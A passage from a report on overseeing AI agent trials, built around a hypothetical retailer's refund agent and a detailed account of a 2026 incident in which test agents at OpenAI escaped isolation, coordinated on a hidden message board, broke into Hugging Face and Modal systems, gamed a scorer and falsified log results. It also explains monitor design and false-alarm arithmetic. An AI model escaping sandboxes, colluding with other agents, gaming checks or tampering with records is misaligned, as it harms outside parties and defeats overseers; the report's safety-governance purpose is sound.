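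Even the quarter is very uncertain. Wiblin estimates that the 5% represents two or three organisations. If three of the ten organisations that ran pilots succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The report also applies the 5% to organisations in one place and to pilots in another, so it's unclear what the figure refers to. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, likewise complains that it's unclear from the chart how its samples relate.

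The definition of success is also a problem. A tool counted as successful only if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that helped modestly would count as a failure, so failure by this definition does not mean zero return. Werbach (2025) read the report several times without finding where the 95% came from, and in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* called for the full data or a retraction.

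Wiblin adds that all four authors work on AI agent systems, which the report recommends as the remedy. Raynovich's firm also has an interest, since it is building a database of successful AI projects, which Raynovich acknowledges is biased towards success. The report itself describes its figures as only "directionally accurate". Its interviews are still useful, but it can't support a precise failure rate.

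Forecasts need even more caution. Process Excellence Network's *Gartner* reports a prediction that almost half of agent projects will be scrapped by 2028. It also reports a poll on how much organisations were investing in agents, but the 3,412 respondents had chosen to attend a Gartner webinar on the subject.

S&P Global found that the average organisation scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept. A high rate of abandoned pilots isn't necessarily bad, because a trial that shows an agent isn't good enough has served its purpose. Sean Bruich, chief technology officer of the drug company Amgen, told Oreskovic's roundtable that companies should try many ideas and be strict about which ones they expand.

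Stalling and unplanned growth can also happen together. MIT NANDA describes employees who use personal AI tools several times a day while their company's official project is stuck in the pilot phase. The retailer's agent handles most refunds but has never passed a formal review, so a manager could honestly report it in a survey as a pilot that hasn't reached production. None of these surveys reports how many pilots became essential without approval, so we don't know how common the problem is.

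### Designs that force a decision

The simplest protection is an expiry date that the software enforces. If the retailer approves the refund agent for eight weeks, its payment key should stop working after eight weeks. The trial then continues only if a named person renews the key, whereas with an ordinary key it continues until someone remembers to end it. Each raised limit and extra permission should expire the same way.

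An expiry date works only while the retailer can do without the agent. In month six, letting the key expire would stop all refunds, so somebody would renew it without looking at the evidence. At every renewal, the retailer should therefore check whether its staff could still handle requests without the agent. It might require that they could always handle at least 95% of them, which would mean keeping at least 38 of the forty clerks in the job or able to return to it quickly. That would give up most of the savings the agent was supposed to bring. Once the evidence is good enough, the retailer may sensibly decide to depend more on the agent, and because someone has made that decision, they can plan for an outage.

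Caps catch growth earlier. At 40 requests a day and up to $50 each, the agent should never need to pay more than $2,000 in a day. If the payment service enforces that total, the mistaken reissue of the March sale refunds stops at $2,000 instead of reaching $120,000. If the pilot is also capped at five users, a sixth clerk's request to join fails, and someone has to ask for a larger trial.

Spending on the AI service itself needs a cap too, partly because a rising bill can reveal unreported use if someone checks it. In about 11% of the organisations Gartner surveyed, the respondent didn't know what their own function had spent on AI in 2025.

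Test and production systems need separate credentials, so that an agent working on one cannot change the other. Replit similarly separated its test and production databases after Lemkin's loss. An agent should also have its own account instead of using its operator's. The refunds manager may be able to change prices and delete customer records, but an agent that helps with refunds needs neither power. Separate accounts also make it clear from the logs which changes the agent made and which the manager made.

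An inventory of dependencies lists everything that would be affected if the agent stopped. For each item, the retailer would record who relies on it, what they would do instead, and how long they could wait. People forget informal arrangements, so the list should start from access logs rather than a questionnaire. The retailer can then test the list by switching the agent off for two hours on a quiet morning each month. The warehouse program would stop receiving refund reasons, and its owner would call to ask why. The clerks would also practice the old process, and the IT department would have a reason to keep the payment screen.

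Someone has to be responsible for the agent after the pilot's first weeks. According to Boston University's article, a technical team can carry most of the responsibility during an experiment, but this arrangement stops working once the system influences decisions in several departments. The retailer should name who monitors the agent, who approves changes, and who can pause it.

Companies can tie reviews of an agent to how widely people use it. Microsoft's *Scaling AI with purpose* distinguishes personal, team and enterprise agents, and says that expanding one beyond its original group generally prompts a review. In its main example, a financial company began with an agent that helped branch staff find the right form and could not approve transactions. The distinction is sensible, though the account is partly an advertisement, since Microsoft sells software for building such agents.

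An agent can move from one category to the next without anyone noticing. Suppose a clerk writes an agent to summarise complaints and shares it with a colleague, who connects it to the team's mailbox. To catch this, the retailer can define the boundaries by events its systems can detect, such as a second user, access to a shared mailbox, or the first contact with customer data or use by another department. Tech Observer describes a similar proposal from the consultancy HFS Research, in which a project needs documented evidence of performance and monitoring before it counts as "pilot ready" or "scale ready".

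Few organisations seem prepared for this. In Deloitte's survey, nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, but only 21% of those companies said they had a mature way to govern them.

Too many reviews could make the problem worse. In MIT NANDA's research, the best-performing mid-sized companies went from pilot to full use in about 90 days, while large companies took nine months or longer. An employee who has to wait nine months for an official agent may use a personal account in the meantime, where the employer has no logs, caps or expiry dates. The retailer could avoid this by letting any clerk start a small trial the same day, with made-up data and a key that expires in two weeks. It could keep the slower review for agents that need real customers' details or the power to make payments.

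## Why did early warnings not stop OpenAI's tests in July 2026?

OpenAI had three warnings that agents in its tests were going out of bounds before those agents broke into another company's systems. The tests continued after the first two warnings and stopped for about two days after the third. Staff understood much of what they saw but had no shared way to rate how serious it was, and some of it never reached the people leading the response.

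The tests used ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. In July 2026, agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A few of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

### Four warnings

According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, an agent first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC on 19 July.

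| Warning | Response | Time before the breach | Time before the first stops on 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May: a team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and sees forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports none | 46 days | 54 days |
| 27 June: a security tool flags suspicious network activity | On-call staff trace it to the tests and advise that stopping is not required | 14 days | 22 days |
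| 4–5 July: an internal server fails, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | Repairs, then a restart on 7 July | 6 days | 14 days |
| 19 July, 12:03: a security tool flags unusual account activity | Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 | None (8 days after it) | About five and a half hours |

### What staff saw in May and June

In May, OpenAI was training several research models, and some of their tasks were accidentally impossible. One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using web links it couldn't open because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. On 12 May, another agent was missing a file and left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software. More agents found the note and added their own, until the server had become a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

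By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time, but OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a companion post to the technical report, the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July outage.

The alert on 27 June led to a better investigation. Responders correctly traced the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test. The test's agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. But the on-call staff then advised that the test could continue. By then, agents had held administrator access to the server for about a day, and they kept it until the outage a week later.

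OpenAI hasn't published the reasoning behind that advice. One likely reason is that hacking tests are supposed to produce suspicious activity, so tracing an alert to a test can feel like resolving it. The damage by then would also have looked small.

Judging by OpenAI's planned remedy, the person on call in June probably also had to rate something unfamiliar without much guidance. The company is developing a scale that sets out which behaviours staff must escalate and how to respond at each level of severity. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI says such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

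The message board was a more serious warning sign than the damage suggested. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the July tests for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, and about 1,200 of them, at most 6%, used the message board. But of 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% joined the attack.

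The agents that found the board were often already looking for ways to cheat, so the board didn't create all of this behaviour, but it let one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others within hours. Some agents read the plans, judged them unethical and declined to take part, but there were too few of them to stop the attack.

The June decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts its staff investigated and rightly dismissed. If there were hundreds, stopping every test would have been very disruptive, and the fair criticism is that nobody had decided in advance which alerts justified stopping a test. OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on whether it should have responded earlier. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the companion post says they "should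 have".

### Repaired and restarted

Agents used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found user accounts and software that agents had added, and realised that agents had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. By early 6 July, a rebuilt version was running without the shared credentials or the flaw that agents had used to gain control. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the software's developer. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

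These repairs were quick and sensible, but they fixed only the faults that responders had found. The rebuilt server still had other flaws, and agents were back on the internet by 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined.

Rebuilding the server erased the message board as a side effect, but agents had a new one running by the afternoon of 8 July. The research model had gone through part of its training while the first board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems that were off limits. Erasing the messages did not change what the model had learned. The retailer would make a similar mistake if it discovered that its refund agent had been raising its own payment limit, and simply reset the limit and switched the agent back on.

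Both the OpenAI team in May and the on-call staff in June had seen an agent using the message board. If either group had told the leaders handling the outage, those leaders might have asked why agents in supposedly separate runs kept attacking the same server. It is impossible to know whether they would then have delayed the restart.

There was also little evidence that the repair had worked. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone found this reassuring, but nobody should have. If each attempt had the same chance of success, three failures in a row would still be consistent with a chance as high as 63% per attempt, by the same 5% convention used for clean trials ($1-0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$). The agents also looked for new methods until one worked, rather than repeating the same attempt.

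### The breach and the last alert

OpenAI reports no alert to its staff between the restart and 19 July. On 9 July, its network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. A blocked attempt can warn staff before any harm occurs, but only if they are told about it.

Hugging Face noticed the intruders itself and locked them out on 13 July. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected.

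The alert that finally led to a stop concerned OpenAI's own systems. It came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, which was 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. By 14:43 UTC, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. The agents later gained administrator control of a group of research computers. If responders had stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, they would probably have prevented both.

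All three alerts from OpenAI's monitoring came on weekends, and the one on 5 July fell on the Independence Day weekend. OpenAI doesn't blame staffing, so this may be a coincidence. The intruders also spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face (2026) says in its *Security incident disclosure* that it has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

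OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

OpenAI took longer to stop everything than to stop the first runs. It had fully blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and it halted all training and use of the research model on 25 July. This halt was separate from its later pause in training models meant for release. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family that was still in light use.

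### Tasks that no model had solved

The 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved were 22% of ExploitGym's 898, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the July message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Part of this is unsurprising, since agents have more reason to ask for help with hard tasks. Agents on hard tasks may also have worked longer and so had more time to find the board. But Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found that those that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The first message on the main July board was a request for help with an impossible task.

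It isn't clear how many tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% can't be solved using the flaw the agent is supposed to exploit. That is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models had never solved. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scoring checked only the final answer, so models may have solved some of these tasks by another route.

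The agents didn't know that the scorer checked only their answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would also check how they got the answer. They spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't using, when they could have submitted their answers on the first day and received full marks.

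Removing the 198 tasks would have taken away much of the motive, but also some of the test's value, because a dangerous new ability would first appear on a task that no model has solved. Letting agents report, without losing marks, that a task seems impossible would preserve more of that value. This worked when Anthropic added the option to a replay of one of its own incidents. OpenAI now says it is training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

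OpenAI could have seen this risk before the restart. Its own records showed which tasks no model had solved, and the ExploitGym paper had warned that some might have no solution. Impossible tasks had also led to the first message board in May. The agents that restarted on 7 July still had the same kind of task, and some had enough computing budget to keep trying for days.

### Would OpenAI's new monitoring have caught it?

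Before the incident, OpenAI used AI models to monitor most of its internal coding agents and many of its major training runs, but not the July tests. OpenAI says that if its current monitoring system had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

There was plausibly time to act before the breach. It began at 04:38 on 11 July, more than three days after agents had regained internet access and about two and a half days after they had set up the new message board. There was plenty to detect, and the agents often described their plans openly. In one example OpenAI published, an agent wrote that it was attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then carried on.

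OpenAI has published less about how it tested the claim. It used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so good results on the same incident partly reflect that prior knowledge. It also gives no false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags every hacking test would have caught this one too, but staff would soon learn to ignore it.

Even a day's notice of the Hugging Face breach might not have protected everyone. At 08:30 on 9 July, about 44 hours before that breach, agents started running their own commands in a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. An alert 30 hours before the breach would be consistent with OpenAI's claim, but it would have come about 14 hours too late for that customer.

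On 27 June, an alert reached the right people and they identified the cause, but the test continued. OpenAI has since told responders to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, the June investigation should have led to a pause, because it confirmed that the alert was real. Without the rule, better monitoring might only have produced another warning that OpenAI didn't take seriously enough.

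### What outsiders found

The assessment by METR and Redwood Research is the most detailed outside account, but it can't show why the warnings failed. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, which did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, its own investigation or its planned fixes. The period studied began on 26 June, a month after staff first noticed a problem, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later.

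Within those limits, the investigators had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

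There was too much material for people to read, so the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, to analyse it. They caught the model making mistakes and accepting the agents' point of view too readily, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

Wijk and colleagues differ from OpenAI on the agents' motive. They found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since they could already produce the answers. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July, that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Both of its August accounts still describe agents looking for solutions online, and the companion post calls this a primary driver of the incident. But the post adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right answers, because of what they believed about the scorer.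 If the motive was to fool the scorer, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

The two accounts also differ on whether agents tampered with the records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders or monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found false results in at least 96 of the records they received, about 7%, because agents had disguised one command as another. The cases they found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI may have been referring to a different set of logs.

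Wijk and colleagues also noticed that many of the agents, including the eleven that seemed most important in coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. They suspect that something outside the agents ended the runs, but they don't know what, and no one has said they stopped the runs on purpose. So the attack had already weakened before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

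Hugging Face's account differs from OpenAI's mainly on who discovered the breach. OpenAI first said that its security team had found the activity "internally". That was true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion into its own systems days earlier. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

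The companies also give slightly different dates. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face says the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, whereas OpenAI says the compromise of Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July. Hugging Face may be counting the agents' preparations.

OpenAI's first statement also called the test environment "highly isolated" but did not mention that staff had seen agents reach the internet from its research systems in May. The public learned of the missed warnings only in August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that even the August technical report left out the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap by reporting that the instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method.

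No outside investigator has yet published an account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided in May and June. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

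## What should pause, reassess or escalate a trial?

When OpenAI's on-call staff traced the June 2026 alert to a hacking test, they had to judge for themselves whether to stop the test. A trigger is an event with a response chosen in advance, so the person on call only has to work out whether the event has happened.

The right response depends mostly on how much more damage the agent could do while people investigate. If it could do a lot, they should pause it before investigating. If they understand the problem and it is limited, narrowing the trial may be enough. Reassessment and escalation can accompany either response, or be enough on their own when the agent has done no damage.

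### When to pause at once

An attempt to cross a boundary should trigger a pause even if it fails. Suppose the refund agent tries to open the payroll database and is denied access. The attempt does no harm, but the agent has tried to act outside its scope, and the next barrier it tries may be weaker. IMDA suggests alerts for attempted unauthorised access and for repeated failed attempts to use a tool. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise giving priority to cases where a guardrail stopped the agent or a reviewer refused its request. They also recommend flagging differences between an agent's stated plans and its actions.

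A refused request can have an innocent cause, such as an instruction that names a folder someone has since moved. The retailer can therefore start by pausing only that run while someone reads its log, and stop the whole trial if the attempt succeeded or another run does the same thing.

Actual harm should also stop the agent if it could happen again. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list. The removal achieved what the agent's user had asked for, but the user hadn't explicitly approved it and the agent couldn't reverse it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treats the incident as specification gaming, in which an agent meets its objective through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intention. Only one customer lost a place, but the agent might have done the same for the next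 user who asked.

A harm trigger has to name specific events, such as money reaching the wrong card or the agent changing the record of a customer unrelated to the request. Anyone can check whether these happened, whereas a trigger like "any serious harm" leaves the person on call to decide what is serious.

An agent should also be stopped when people can no longer see what it is doing, even if it has done nothing wrong. The retailer approved its trial on the condition that a monitor and a full log would show what the agent did. If the monitor crashes, the trial no longer meets that condition. IMDA recommends denying an agent's actions by default when the approval system fails, for example because supervisors are unreachable or no policy covers a new kind of action.

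Missing log entries are harder to notice than a crashed monitor. Qi and colleagues list the completeness of an agent's records as one of the signals to check before release. During the trial, the retailer can compare the payment service's list of refunds with the agent's log every hour, and stop the agent if the log is missing a refund. The joint guidance also recommends several independent monitoring systems, so that staff can check an agent's reports against system logs.

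### When to narrow

Some errors are normal, so a trial needs a set limit on how many are acceptable before someone steps in. One way to set it is an error budget, the number of failures an organisation will accept over a period. Zhao and colleagues note that error budgets give operators of online services an explicit test of whether a fault counts as an incident. If the retailer accepts wrong decisions on 2% of the 1,600 requests in its eight-week rollout, the budget is 32 errors. An agent that makes 20 errors in the first two weeks needs closer supervision, even though it is still within the budget.

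The retailer also needs a daily limit, to catch sudden changes. At a 2% error rate, 40 requests produce 0.8 errors on an average day. If four errors in one day trigger narrowing, an agent that is performing exactly as expected still has about a 28% chance of reaching that limit at least once in 40 working days. With a limit of five, the chance falls to about 5%, but detection is slower. An agent whose error rate had jumped to 10% would take 2.7 days on average to reach the higher limit, compared with 1.7 days for the lower one. (These figures assume that errors are independent and that somebody notices them the same day.)

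Narrowing the trial suits ordinary errors because the retailer knows roughly what is going wrong and wants to keep learning. It can have clerks approve every payment, or remove from the agent's work the product line where most of the mistakes occur.

Narrowing also helps when reviewers have too much to check. If a clerk needs two minutes to check a proposed refund properly, they can check at most 30 an hour. If 45 arrive every hour, the queue grows or the checking gets worse. The retailer could send the agent fewer requests once the flow passes 25 an hour. Besides review times, IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

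In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing simulated training tasks for its models faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to judge each task that the automated checks flagged. In April, the company stopped all changes to these tasks for roughly a month while it rebuilt the review process. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks then in use, and reinstated those tasks only after fixing them.

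### When to reassess

A new tool, data source, user group, dependent system or model version should prompt another risk review, even if the agent is performing well. IMDA advises organisations to define in advance which changes require a review, because a change to one agent can affect others connected to it.

*Governed Capability Evolution* also tested such reviews over six rounds of upgrades to its simulated robot arm. When each new version immediately replaced the old one, the arm succeeded at 72.9% of its tasks, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the final round. With reviews, a new version had to pass four checks before it took over: whether existing programs could still use it, whether existing rules still constrained it, whether its behaviour had become worse, and whether rollback still worked. Task success fell to 67.4%, but there were no unsafe activations.

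The reviews reduced performance by about five and a half percentage points, which seems worthwhile for a robot arm or an agent that pays refunds. *Governed Capability Evolution* reports that when new versions went wrong after activation, rollback worked in only 79.8% of cases. A team that skips the review and relies on rollback may therefore be unable to restore the earlier version.

If the retailer plans a change, it can keep the existing version running until it has finished the review. If the supplier replaces the model overnight, the retailer should return the agent to shadow mode until it has repeated the tests.

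Smaller approvals can go out of date in the same way. The joint guidance warns about systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, asks again in each new session for permission to edit files. It can also require new approval for a suspicious command that resembles one the user has already allowed.

Events outside the trial can matter as much as changes within it. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to discover break-ins by its own models. Anthropic then paused outside hacking tests of pre-release models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. The retailer should also reassess its agent if another company reports a serious failure with the same model, or if a supplier announces a flaw in one of the agent's tools. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI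 addendum*, written for Australian government agencies, adds changes in constraints and authorisations to what they should monitor.

### When to escalate

New evidence that an agent could do something dangerous should go to people with more authority, because the harm could extend beyond the trial. OpenAI faced this situation in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. In a statement quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *OpenAI tightens controls*, the company said its early tests meant "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Critical is the top level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

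OpenAI acted before it had confirmed Astra's cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow the model's development until suitable safeguards were in place. The company also told the US government that the release would be delayed. If the rule had applied only after OpenAI confirmed the capabilities, the model would have been under weaker controls during the tests meant to confirm them.

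At the retailer, the equivalent might be the agent finding a way to raise its own payment limit during a sandbox test. The refunds manager could pause the trial, but the flaw may affect every system that uses the same payment service, so the finance director and the head of security need to know.

The trial should also stop when its approved period ends, and any request for a new one should go to someone who can approve it. The retailer has to remove the agent's accounts as well as let its keys expire. The Digital Transformation Agency warns that organisations that don't do this promptly may leave behind working access and an agent that is still active.

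### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Monitors can raise false alerts, so staff need to know what to do before they have worked out whether an alert is real. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) sets two 30-minute limits. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

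In June, staff needed a reason to stop the test. Under the new rule they need a reason to let it continue, which mainly makes a difference when nobody is sure.

The pause still depends on people answering the page and following the rule. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds within a short time. An agent can also do a lot in an hour. On 11 July, agents posted working Hugging Face credentials on their message board within 26 minutes of first obtaining confidential data from the company. Even if a monitor had detected the data access immediately, staff who used the full half hour could have been too late to keep the credentials from spreading.

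Anthropic's monitor, by contrast, blocks a suspicious action and ends the task before anyone investigates. A false alarm ends one task unnecessarily, but a correct one may prevent the harm entirely. But the monitor checks for a fairly narrow set of actions, such as attempts to leave a test environment. OpenAI's also checks whole sequences of activity for signs of data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, which may become clear only after many steps that each look harmless. An organisation can use both methods by automatically blocking actions that are easy to recognise and hard to undo, and investigating other suspicious activity within a set time.

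OpenAI requires its monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It monitors all use of Astra with tools. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, although this varies a lot. To limit the computing needed, simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of one) and pass suspicious cases to larger AI investigators.

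These investigators partly rely on the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others that found such reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the company designs its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in this reasoning. A responder should therefore check what the agent did before dismissing an alert.

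### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor will produce mostly false alarms if real violations are rare. Suppose an AI company performs 20,000 test runs a day. Its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs, which is about 20 false alarms a day. One run in 100,000 involves a real violation, or 0.2 a day, and the monitor catches 90% of them, or 0.18 a day. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

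$$\frac{0.18}{0.18+20}\approx 0.9\%$$

Staff would see about 111 false alarms for every real one, and a real one only every five or six days. If one person from each of three teams spent half an hour on every alarm, that would take 30 working hours a day, almost all of them spent on false alarms. A company can therefore page people only for the most serious alerts.

Catching every violation would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1%, while cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to about 8%. A second, more careful monitor can remove some false alarms by rechecking what the first one flags, provided that the two don't make the same mistakes. For example, two monitors that both treat an agent's reasoning as reliable may both miss an attack.

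The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common violations are. In Anthropic's July review, about one run in 23,500 involved a break-in. At that rate, about 3.7% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

At the same false-alarm rate, a small trial produces far fewer false alarms than general use. With 40 requests a day, a monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag a refund about once every 25 working days, so it is practical for the retailer to stop the agent at every alarm. In general use, with 2,000 requests a day, the retailer would get two false alarms a day and would need a better way to sort them.

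### When a pause is still worth its cost

A 99% chance that an alarm is false doesn't settle whether to pause. Let $p$ be the chance that the alarm is real, $H$ the further harm that a pause would prevent, and $C$ the cost of pausing. On average, pausing is worthwhile when

$$pH > C$$

$H$ covers only the harm that is still avoidable, because a pause can't recover data that an agent has already copied.

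In the AI company's case, $p$ is 0.9%. If pausing a single run costs $20 in lost computing and staff time, it is worthwhile when a real violation would cause more than about $2,240 of further harm. A break-in at another company could easily cost far more. Pausing the entire test programme might cost $50,000, which would be worthwhile only if a real violation would cause more than about $5.6 million of further harm.

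Investigating alarms changes these figures. Suppose that staff can dismiss 19 out of 20 false alarms within half an hour, and never dismiss a real one. That leaves one false alarm and 0.18 real ones a day, so $p$ rises from 0.9% to about 15%. Stopping the programme is now worthwhile if it prevents more than about $330,000 of harm. The company can therefore stop the suspicious run immediately, as Anthropic's monitor does, and stop the wider programme if staff can't explain the alarm within 30 minutes.

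The retailer can use the same method. If a clerk costs $200 a day and handles 50 requests, having clerks take over the agent's 40 daily requests costs $160 a day. Suppose an alarm indicates that the agent may be about to reissue every refund from the March sale, for a total of $120,000. If the alarm has a 0.9% chance of being real, the expected loss is about $1,070, enough to justify a pause of more than six days.

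If the payment service limits the agent to $2,000 a day, the expected loss that day is about $18. Counting money alone, that would justify a pause of a little under an hour, which may be long enough to read the log. A low cap therefore reduces both losses and the need for long pauses.

A pause becomes more expensive as the retailer depends more on its agent. Once most of the clerks have gone, stopping for a day leaves 1,200 requests unhandled, and the same calculation may favour letting an agent that is behaving suspiciously continue. The calculation would be correct, but the retailer would have lost pausing as a safeguard.

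The calculation is only as accurate as its estimates of $p$ and $H$. Nobody knows $p$ precisely for a new agent, and $H$ may include harm to outsiders that doesn't appear in the organisation's accounts. When a plausible loss is enormous or irreversible, it makes more sense to set a firm rule in advance than to have someone estimate probabilities during an incident.

### What official guidance specifies

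The official guidance of 2026 describes many triggers and responses but gives few numbers. The joint guidance from six agencies recommends protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions after unexpected behaviour, and monitoring that prompts an alert or a pause when activity looks unusual. Uncertain agents should by default stop and refer the matter to a person. The joint guidance also advises organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but sets no numerical limits.

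The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and leaves organisations to decide how much risk they will tolerate.

The first version of Singapore's framework, which IMDA published in January, comes closer to a trigger table. It proposes that people review lower-priority alerts at a scheduled time, and that higher-priority alerts halt the agent until a person has assessed them. After a catastrophic malfunction or compromise, the organisation should consider ending the agent's work and switching to a fallback. The framework suggests too many repeated tool calls within a given period as one trigger, but doesn't specify the number of calls or the length of the period.

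In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency asks agencies to document escalation pathways and to provide for human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions.

Exact limits are easier to find in companies' own practices. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company in one of IMDA's case studies, has an agent that fills in security questionnaires. If its answer doesn't pass two quality checks within three attempts, the system ends the run. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, sets a new cap each month on the total its payroll agent can transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. OpenAI's half-hour limit is the clearest, but it applies to people's response time rather than the agent's behavior.

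Official bodies have good reason not to set one acceptable error rate for everyone, since a 2% error rate may be fine for sorting photographs but intolerable for drug doses. But they could ask each organisation to write down its own limits before a trial and explain how it chose them. Otherwise, a company can promise to halt its agent for high-priority alerts and then never classify an alert as high priority.

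### A trigger table for the refund agent

The retailer's one-page table covers its limited rollout of 40 requests a day for eight weeks, with a $50 limit per refund. The numbers are illustrative, and a larger trial would need different ones.

| Kind of trigger | What happens | First response | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attempt | The agent tries to use a tool, account or file outside its scope, even if a control blocks it | Pause that run | Pause the trial if the attempt succeeded or a second run does the same |
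| Actual harm | A customer gets two refunds for one order, or money reaches the wrong card | Pause the trial | Contact the customer and check all similar payments |
| Error rate | Five wrong decisions in a day, or 20 in two weeks | Narrow: a clerk approves every payment | Reassess if errors continue for another week |
| Planned change | Someone requests a new tool, data source, user group, dependent system or model version | Reassess before making the change | Repeat the tests that the change could affect |
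| Unplanned change | The supplier replaces the model, or logs show an unapproved user or program | Return to shadow mode, or cut off the unapproved user or program | Reassess |
| Loss of oversight | The monitor stops, or a refund is missing from the agent's log | Pause the trial | Recover the records and check every payment made in the gap |
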